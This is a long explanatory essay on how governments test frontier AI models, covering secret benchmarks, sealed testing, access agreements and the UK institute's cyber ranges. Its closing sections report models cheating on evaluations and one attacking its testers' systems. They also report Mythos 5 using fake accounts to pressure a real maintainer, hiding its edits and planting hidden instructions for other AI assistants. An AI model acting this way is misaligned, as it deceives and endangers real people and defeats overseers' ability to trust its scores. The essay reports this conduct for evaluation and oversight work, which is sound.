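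This probably affects DualChem already. Unless Scale made special arrangements, testing 30 frontier models meant sending the questions to several companies' servers. The questions were new to the models on the first run, but nobody outside those companies can be sure that the next generation won't have seen them. PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI has used on Chinese models, has the same problem whenever a tester runs it on somebody else's machines. In reporting Gemini 3.5 Flash's results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, Google (2026) calls the set of tasks "semi-private", a term that fits any secret test that has passed through a developer's servers.

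Scores leak information too, even if the questions stay secret. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model, and luck typically moves each score by two points. The best of the 27 will score about four points above its true level on average, so a developer that announces only that version will seem to have made progress. Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, in which one frontier developer tried 27 private versions and published the top scorer.

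The effect builds up if the developer repeatedly changes the model, resubmits it, and keeps only the changes that raise the score. Some of those changes will be real improvements, and others will only suit these particular questions. After enough rounds, the model fits the test even though its developer has never seen it.

AITE's rules partly address this, because NIST posts the results of every system it tests along with the submitter's name, so all 27 attempts would be visible. However, the road map doesn't limit repeat submissions, and only the queue slows them down. Scale and the US institute chose almost the opposite rules when they announced their partnership in February 2025. FedScoop reported that companies could test a model once and then decide whether to share the result with government institutes. Allowing only one attempt preserves the test very well, but optional sharing lets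 companies withhold bad results, which makes the published scores look better than the full set.

Tests also stop being useful without any leak when models become good enough to solve every task. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer useful for measuring what newer models can do. The recent gains were mostly on the difficult tasks, which researchers also think matter most for real-world risk. A tester can therefore lose many easy questions without much harm, but has to replace the hard ones, which take experts the longest to write.

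### Letting outsiders check the tasks

The public has to trust the competence of a held-out test's owner, and even careful owners can make mistakes. The private version of CVE-Bench counted a crashed server as a successful attack until CAISI's staff read the logs. Anyone could have reported the same flaw in a public benchmark. The problem is worse with classified benchmarks, because outsiders may not even know what kind of task is in them.

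Some tests can be made public. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, by osint4cbrne, proposes an openly released benchmark for chemical security, built on events that are already public. A model would see fragments such as an odd customs record or a picture of a factory and have to spot the warning sign. Because the test contains nothing hazardous, anyone could repeat it and challenge its labels. This approach suits testing whether AI can help analysts detect a weapons programme, but it can't replace a test of whether AI would help someone run one. Developers could also still train on the benchmark.

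Where the tasks must stay secret, the owner can publish a sample with little loss of precision. If DualChem's 600 questions are a random draw from a larger pool and a model tries each one once, the margin of error around a score of 67% is about 3.8 percentage points. Releasing 60 questions and scoring on the other 540 widens it only to 4.0. The sample also helps readers judge the full set. If 30 of the 600 questions were faulty, a random 60 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

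Those odds hold only if the owner doesn't choose the sample. An owner who picks the 60 best questions will make a poor test look sound. It can rule this out by committing to the tasks in advance with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. The procedure would go like this:

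1. Before the first model runs, the owner adds a random string to each question, so that nobody can confirm a guess, and publishes the 600 fingerprints.

2. A public lottery picks 60 of them.

3. The owner releases those questions with their random strings, and anyone can recompute the fingerprints to check that the owner hasn't swapped or edited them.

If the owner ever releases the questions, the remaining 540 fingerprints will let outsiders confirm that these are the ones it used, so the owner cannot quietly drop questions on which a favoured model did badly. Such a commitment does not prove that the questions are good, because bad questions can be fingerprinted too. AITE's road map does not include a commitment of this kind.

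Another option is to let a few outsiders see the whole test under a confidentiality agreement. They can check for wrong answers, ambiguous wording and biased topic selection, then publish a verdict without revealing the questions. The public then doesn't have to rely on the owner alone. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does a looser version of this for AILuminate, its benchmark of harmful requests. Working groups with outside members write the hazard categories and the rules for what counts as a violation. Data providers write the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms. Most working group members don't see the prompts, so outsiders can dispute the standard but not whether a given prompt fits it.

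The owner can also retire old tasks and then publish them. Questions that every current model solves are good candidates because they no longer distinguish between models. Publication lets outsiders audit past results a year or two later, which gives the owner a reason to be careful now. This works well for questions about quantum dots or genomes, but much less well for questions about chemical weapons, which may still help a criminal after they stop being useful as tests. The owner also needs a supply of new tasks. MLCommons, for example, keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed.

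### Testing with both sides' secrets sealed

None of these remedies stops a developer from reading questions that arrive on its own servers. CAISI started looking into a technical remedy in March 2026, when it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing on data that its owners don't want to share. The two will study how to test AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, and the results are meant to feed into voluntary standards (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). NIST's example of a use is measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity, and it didn't announce any test of a frontier model.

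OpenMined's software, PySyft, relies on a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its working memory with keys that even the machine's owner can't read. The developer and the evaluator use it as a shared environment that neither controls.

1. One of them rents the enclave from a cloud company. The enclave issues a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running, and both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on.

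2. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code. The data travel in encrypted form.

3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, but the blacked-out parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

4. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on, and shuts down.

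In 2024, an early trial involving Anthropic and the UK institute used only GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) and supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model on prompts from AILuminate's unused reserve, on subjects that included chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the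 prompts nor the model's answers.

The protection was imperfect. Google couldn't run the model entirely on open-source components without a large engineering effort, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint. The general guarantee is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to break the secrecy. That was less reassuring here because Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test. A government could ask to use a rival's cloud, but the developer might then worry about the security of its model weights.

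Another obstacle is that the project has yet to extend the method to the largest models, which need many machines working together. Flash Lite, by contrast, fitted on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues say most of the delay comes from people negotiating the legal agreements and reviewing the code.

If those problems are solved, a government could use the same questions for longer and on more companies' models, but the questions would be harder to check. In an ordinary test, a developer that sees the prompts can complain that one is ambiguous or that the evaluator marked a good answer wrong. Google could not make such complaints about AVERI's test.

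## Access: what developers let governments test

In the sealed test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, AVERI controlled the prompts, but Google decided which model to supply. Similarly, a government can write a test and keep it secret, but the developer decides which model and version the government can test, with which safeguards, and for how long.

### The American agreements

The US government signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under each company's memorandum, the US AI Safety Institute (now called CAISI) would get access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson,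 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. The Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website that same month, without explanation. The new agreements support testing in classified settings, where cleared staff can presumably use material too sensitive for an ordinary server. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

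In this announcement, CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations and said that developers "frequently" supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed. "Frequently" implies that they sometimes don't, and CAISI hasn't published a list of which evaluations used which kind of model. A reader who learns only that CAISI tested a model can't tell whether the testers saw its full ability or whether safeguards blocked some of their requests.

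Some of the work is joint research. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the company will develop datasets and procedures with NIST for probing models for unexpected behaviour and misuse. Microsoft says it joined because governments have national security expertise that a company lacks, which is plausible. But any dataset Microsoft helps write is not a held-out test for its own models.

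CAISI can't make a developer act on what it finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) points out that nobody at the companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the agency.

### The British agreements

The UK institute also relies on developers' consent. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists memoranda between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the institute. A partnership with Google DeepMind, begun in November 2025, provides for shared data access and joint publications. Its subjects include chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Microsoft's British agreement covers dangerous abilities, safeguards, and how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations.

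These arrangements have produced results the companies might not have reached alone. In 2025, the institute attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological safeguards and found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks (methods of bypassing a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests).

Access became less dependable in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute, although comparable American bodies had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic had not explained why. The institute's director, Henry de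 Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* summarises a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the British until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Either officials apply the policy unevenly or the Americans finished testing Astra early enough for the British to test it before release too. Either way, a developer's home government can also influence access by asking the developer to withhold a model.

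### What the published terms leave open

The American and British announcements include no minimum testing time and no right to see a model's internal reasoning. They also don't specify whether testers may keep a copy of the model, or keep using it, to repeat tests when better attack methods are invented. The 2024 memoranda cover "major new models", but the announcement doesn't make clear who decides which models are major. The UK institute can release some of its work with Google DeepMind through joint publications, but neither side has said who makes the final decision on publishing an unwelcome finding. The full agreements may deal with all of this, but the public hasn't seen them.

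The version tested matters too, since a developer can keep training a model after handing over a copy. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a copy saved later in the model's development, finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

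Luck could explain the first difference, since two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap that large in favour of the newer one nearly one time in five. The "Cooling Tower" result is harder to attribute to luck, because no model had completed it before. Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, so a statement about what "Mythos Preview" could do in April was out of date within weeks. The institute avoided misleading anyone by stating which checkpoint it had used. An announcement only that a government has tested a model doesn't identify the checkpoint.

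### Why a failure to find danger proves so little

Limited access does little to weaken a finding that a model is dangerous. If a tester has two days with a model with all its safeguards on and still gets it to produce a working attack on a hospital's network, the danger exists, and more time and fewer safeguards could only have made the model look worse.

Suppose the tester has the same guarded model for a week, can't see its reasoning, and finds nothing dangerous. The tester has to rule out several other explanations before anyone concludes that the model is safe.

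1. The safeguards may have stopped a model that has the ability. To rule this out, the tester also needs a version without them.

2. A way round the safeguards may exist that nobody found in a week. Only more time, or more testers, makes this less likely.

3. The model may have recognised the test and behaved better than it otherwise would. The tester needs at least to read its reasoning.

4. The developer may release something different. The tester needs the final version, or another look after release.

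The second explanation can be put in numbers. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a weakness that takes a skilled tester 100 hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. The probability of missing an existing weakness for t hours is then e^(−t/100), and the probability that the weakness exists, given that the tester found nothing, is

P = e^(−t/100) / (1 + e^(−t/100))

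Suppose a weakness takes an average of 100 hours to find, with the same chance of success in every hour. One person working a 40-hour week will miss it 67% of the time. If testers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that such a weakness exists, a week without finding it lowers that probability only to 40%. After 300 hours without finding it, or two and a half weeks for three people, the probability falls to about 5%. In practice, nobody knows the average in advance, and a guess could be far off, since the UK institute found a fortyfold difference in effort between two models. Criminals also have no deadline, so they can keep looking after the testers' time runs out.

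A developer and a government already disagree about the third explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during one of the UK institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated. The models' actions alone can't settle this, since a model that suspects a test may act exactly like one that is better trained. Their written reasoning helps but doesn't fully resolve the question.

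### Government tests in developers' safety claims

Developers report outside tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found but none that CAISI found.

Such a list is good evidence that the faults on it were real. A developer has little reason to invent an embarrassing weakness in its own product, and it may well have fixed the weakness by the time the card appears. But the list also lends the card some of the government's authority, and readers may take it to mean that the institute looked everywhere and that the developer has dealt with whatever it found. Neither conclusion is justified unless readers also know how long the institute tested, which version it tested, and what a retest showed after the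 fixes. Because the developer writes the card, readers see only the findings it chose to include, described in its own words, unless the institute publishes a separate account.

Transformer treats the absence of CAISI's findings as a sign that the British are better at this work. The cards alone can't show whether that is the reason. CAISI may also have found things that it could report only in a classified setting, or it may have spent its time measuring the abilities of models without safeguards, where there is nothing to break through.

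OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure comes from OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks. De Zoete's letter confirms that the UK institute tested Astra before release, but this doesn't show that the institute checked OpenAI's figure or how Astra did in the institute's own test.

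### The developers' case for limits

Security is the developers' best argument for limiting access, especially to a model that is good at hacking. Spies and criminals would most like to steal a copy without safeguards, and every agency that holds one, or a login to one, gives them another place to steal it from. When Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, after a meeting on 29 May 2026, the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA and the Commission accepted that they had to discuss terms first, judging by Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Testing can also do damage itself. During a test, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software developer who was not part of it.

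Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Reasoning transcripts could help a competitor train a similar model, and source code or an unfinished checkpoint might reveal how the developer built the original. Confidentiality rules reduce this risk, but an expert who has seen a company's methods will still know them when working for somebody else.

Developers can also lose time to testing. Anthropic and OpenAI together released five models in the first 22 days of September 2026. If the American, British and European testers each took two weeks with every model, one after another, they would delay each release by six weeks. Testing at the same time would cut the delay to two weeks, so developers have a reason to dislike the American request to go first.

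These are serious reasons to control who holds a model and how they use it, but they don't justify keeping the conditions of a test secret. A developer could protect all its secrets and still let the government publish how many days the testers had, which version they used, whether the safeguards were on and whether they could read the model's reasoning.

### The European power to compel

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can evaluate a model only when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when it is investigating risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole, typically after an alert from its scientific panel. The demand for access must state its purpose, a deadline,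 and the fines for refusing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills, on paper, most of the gaps in the American and British terms. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, and this access may match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. It may set a minimum speed, so that a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow to use. It may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while the model is running. That could help with models that recognise tests, because a tester might suppress the internal signs of this recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

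The Commission can also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record its tests. If the developer complies, this prevents the leak that makes most secret tests less useful over time, but an outsider would find compliance hard to check. The regulation sets no rule on keeping a copy of the model after the evaluation.

If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Scale AI would probably struggle to qualify because of its ties to Meta and other developers. The developer under test may object to an expert, and the Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

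The Commission has been able to use Article 92 since 2 August 2026 but seems not to have done so by early December. It began with written questions, some of them about developers' use of independent outside evaluations. The AI Office sent these first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, admitted that the Commission had learned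 of some cases from the press. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings against both companies might start within weeks, but a spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

A small staff may be one reason for the slow start. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that would run the evaluations had 36 people in July.

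Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that the current rules don't cover research, testing or development. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express reports both views in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The new regulation lets the Commission block a release as an urgent measure, but only after a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. Under either reading, the EU doesn't get the routine access to models before release that American and British testers have often had without any legal power.

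ENISA's experience suggests that access in Europe still depends a good deal on negotiation. The agency had GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release. It got Mythos five months after Anthropic first announced the model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The version it received was Mythos 5, although 5.1 was already out, according to Techzine. Part of the delay followed US export-control orders, and an EU official told the AFP news agency that the problem could recur. EU fines put little pressure on a company whose own government has forbidden it to share the model.

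The EU also relies on tests that developers arrange themselves. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed its code of practice, which provides for evaluations by outside organisations. Virkkunen says the Act obliges developers to bring in outside experts for very capable models. Because the developer brings in these experts, rather than the Commission as under Article 92, the value of the tests depends heavily on what counts as independent. In June 2026, less than two months before its powers took effect, the AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications to require, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). In autumn it also sought advice on embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work inside the company.

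### Models that anyone can download

Governments need no permission to test an open-weight model, since anyone can download it. They can take as long as they like, remove the safeguards, read all of the model's reasoning, keep the model permanently and publish whatever they find. The UK institute has run open-weight models through its hacking simulations, and CAISI has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

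But these tests usually start after release, when nobody can recall the copies. They also cover models that trail the best closed ones, so the models governments can examine most freely are seldom the ones that worry them most. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI estimated that open models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking ability. Using results up to February 2026, it later found smaller gaps, but warned that these didn't predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

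## Running the tests: the UK institute's tools, results and errors

A tester with access to a model must still decide how long the model may work, which tools it gets and what counts as success. The UK institute publishes more about these decisions than any other government tester and has described several of its own mistakes.

### Inspect, the institute's testing software

In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, the software it wrote for running tests, as open source, so anyone can use or change it for free. A test in Inspect has four main parts. In a hacking test they work like this:

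1. The task is the whole test in one package: the puzzles, the correct flags, and the choice of solver, scorer and sandbox.

2. The solver is the procedure that takes the model from puzzle to answer. It sets the model's instructions and tools, and stops when the model submits a flag or uses up its budget.

3. The scorer marks the answer. A flag needs only a simple comparison, but for a set of laboratory instructions the scorer may be a second AI model with a marking scheme.

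4. The sandbox is where the model's commands run. The rest of Inspect runs outside it, so a model that takes over the sandbox should still be unable to reach the scorer or the answers.

Inspect logs every message and command. Because the parts are separate, a tester can rerun an old test on a new model by changing only the model's name, or keep the model and change only the solver to see how much the tools and instructions affect the results. AISI has since added a library of dozens of ready-made tests, a program for searching the logs, and optstop, which keeps running the tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops the rest.

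A shared tool makes results easier to compare. If two agencies get different scores for the same model, they can exchange code and logs to find out why, which would help in joint work such as the British and American report on the Chinese model Kimi K3. But a fault in a shared part affects everyone who uses it. Two governments could report the same wrong score, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Default settings also spread, since an evaluator in a hurry will probably keep the stock instructions and limits. The code is public, so it has probably ended up in training data, which could help a model recognise a test from its stock wording.

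### Zero Energy

The institute used to rely heavily on public hacking puzzles. It moved on to building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, because the puzzles were too simple, unlike real networks, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a small, weakly defended range.

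Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates the Windows network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its architecture. The network has separate directories of users and machines for the company's corporate, management and research sides. It also has endpoint protection (software that looks for attacks on each machine) and a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work. Unlike in earlier ranges, the institute did not plant a weak route for the models to find.

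A model started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login. Its goal was to recover the hash, or scrambled form, of the password for the research network's main administrator account. An intruder can often use the hash in place of the password. The institute told the models this goal but gave them no hints.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

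The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models' methods also surprised its staff. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

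The amount of computing allowed probably mattered a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In its April tests of Mythos Preview, AISI had capped attempts at the harder hacking puzzles, a different kind of test, at 50 million. If AISI had stopped the Zero Energy runs at the same point, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes would have become failures, though the model might have used fewer tokens if it had known about the limit. AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

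### What the result supports

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed every time in only about one in twenty such sets of runs, so the real rate is probably higher. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks. In the terms NIST's statisticians use, Zero Energy is a benchmark with one question. Repeating the question shows how consistent the model is, but not how much its performance would vary between companies' networks.

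Several conditions made the models' job easier. The institute had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't apply to the public version. The range had automated defences, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. Its software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The institute had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that hides password hashes from intruders, because it didn't work well on simulated machines. This could have helped the models a lot, since their goal was to steal a password hash, but it might have made no difference, because Credential Guard doesn't protect the hashes that Windows stores in the central directory.

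The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network is harder to break into because it has fewer ways in, but is also simpler to search.

The institute also misconfigured a router, which let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal systems directly, without first breaking into the machines on the outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as saying that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". Real companies make this kind of mistake too, and exploiting it takes some skill, but the result can't show whether the models would have got in without it. The next version of the range will test starts outside and inside the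 network separately.

The models had no internet access or human guidance, which may also have held them back. Better software around the model or a bigger budget might have helped. The success is therefore a lower bound on their ability, although *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that an ability shown in one setting may not carry over to another.

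The test therefore supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably take over the most important account in a small Windows network for a few hundred dollars or less, provided its safeguards are off, it already has a foothold in the network, and no human is defending it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes a similar caution from Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, who warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Haigh still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks unaided. This is a reasonable inference, since many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, but it rests on the NCSC's knowledge of those networks as much as on the test.

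OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber-attacks, the top tier of its own scale. The institute says its results support the rating because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. That goes slightly further than its evidence, because the router error let the models skip part of the beginning.

OpenAI and the institute share responsibility for what the public learned and when. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its system card, with the "Critical" rating, on 17 November. The institute published its account two weeks later.

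### Owning up to mistakes

The router error exaggerated an already striking result, and the institute disclosed the error along with the result. A tester that wanted attention would have been tempted to leave it out, so the disclosure makes the institute's other findings, both favourable and unfavourable, somewhat more believable.

The fault raises some doubt about the quality of the institute's work. The NCSC's review of the design didn't prevent it, perhaps because even a sound design can be built incorrectly. It was also at least the third set-up error that the institute had disclosed since July. In one earlier case, a hacking test was impossible to solve. In another, faulty instructions led some models to treat the test as unsolvable by permitted means. The institute can disclose only the errors it finds, and outsiders can't look for others because they can't inspect Zero Energy.

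### Cheating

The model that took the impossible test wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but the institute says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

This is the starkest case in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). The institute counts an action as cheating if it breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal by an unintended route, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Common examples were searching the internet for a solution, attacking a machine that wasn't the target, and probing the testing software for the answer.

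All five models in the study, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, though five models are too few to rule out a trend. The institute thinks the details of each model's training matter more than its capability.

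The institute found the cheating attempts by having another AI model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and every action. Its staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because it misses some, the published rates are minimums.

Asking the models would not have reliably revealed their cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often called it permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't help either, since many models cheated without mentioning it there. Others considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The institute had to exclude GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this part of the study because it didn't have full access to their reasoning, so limited access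 can also hide how a model got its score.

The institute also has people read the transcripts behind every score it publishes to make sure that cheating hasn't raised the result. To the best of its knowledge, no published result includes a successful cheat.

When evaluators catch a model cheating, they still have to decide how to score the tasks it cheated on. If a model solves 60 out of 100 tasks, six of them by cheating, counting those six as failures gives 54%, but the model might have solved some of them honestly if it had kept trying. Leaving them out gives 54 out of 94, or 57%, which assumes that they were no harder than the rest. The difference is small here, but it grows with the amount of cheating. The institute says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

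Hacking tests are also harder to score, because a model that attacks the testing system instead of its target fails the task but still shows some ability to hack. Criminals aren't bound by a test's rules, so a security agency would want to know about the attempt. A careful tester therefore has to report it separately instead of just scoring the run as a failure.

### When tests reached real people

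A week after the institute published its study of cheating, its security staff noticed one of its testing machines sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent under test had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The institute stopped all related tests within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

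AISI's *Incident Report*, disclosed in August, covers 122 runs in which seven models worked on two ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's rate, about one run in five, is a poor guide to what the model would do elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages for others working on the same problem, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

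In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained the program and used the fake accounts it had created to press one of them to approve its change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people files containing malicious code and planted hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI coding assistants to read them. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

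The agents could reach the internet without escaping from their sandbox, because the institute had deliberately left it connected so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the permitted methods couldn't work, which may have led it to try others. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

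The institute says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had a fairly specific warning, because the model with the impossible test had also faced a task it couldn't solve while having a route to the outside world, and had used an external service to attack the institute. The institute responded by further securing its own systems, which didn't protect anyone else on the internet.

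Since the incident, staff must justify internet access for each test. The institute is also adding finer controls on what a test machine can reach, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and extra checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. It began auditing past tests for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR. In the Zero Energy runs, which followed the new approach, the machines were offline and the institute separately monitored the models to keep them within bounds, according to the Romanian outlet cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Testing offline is less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up.

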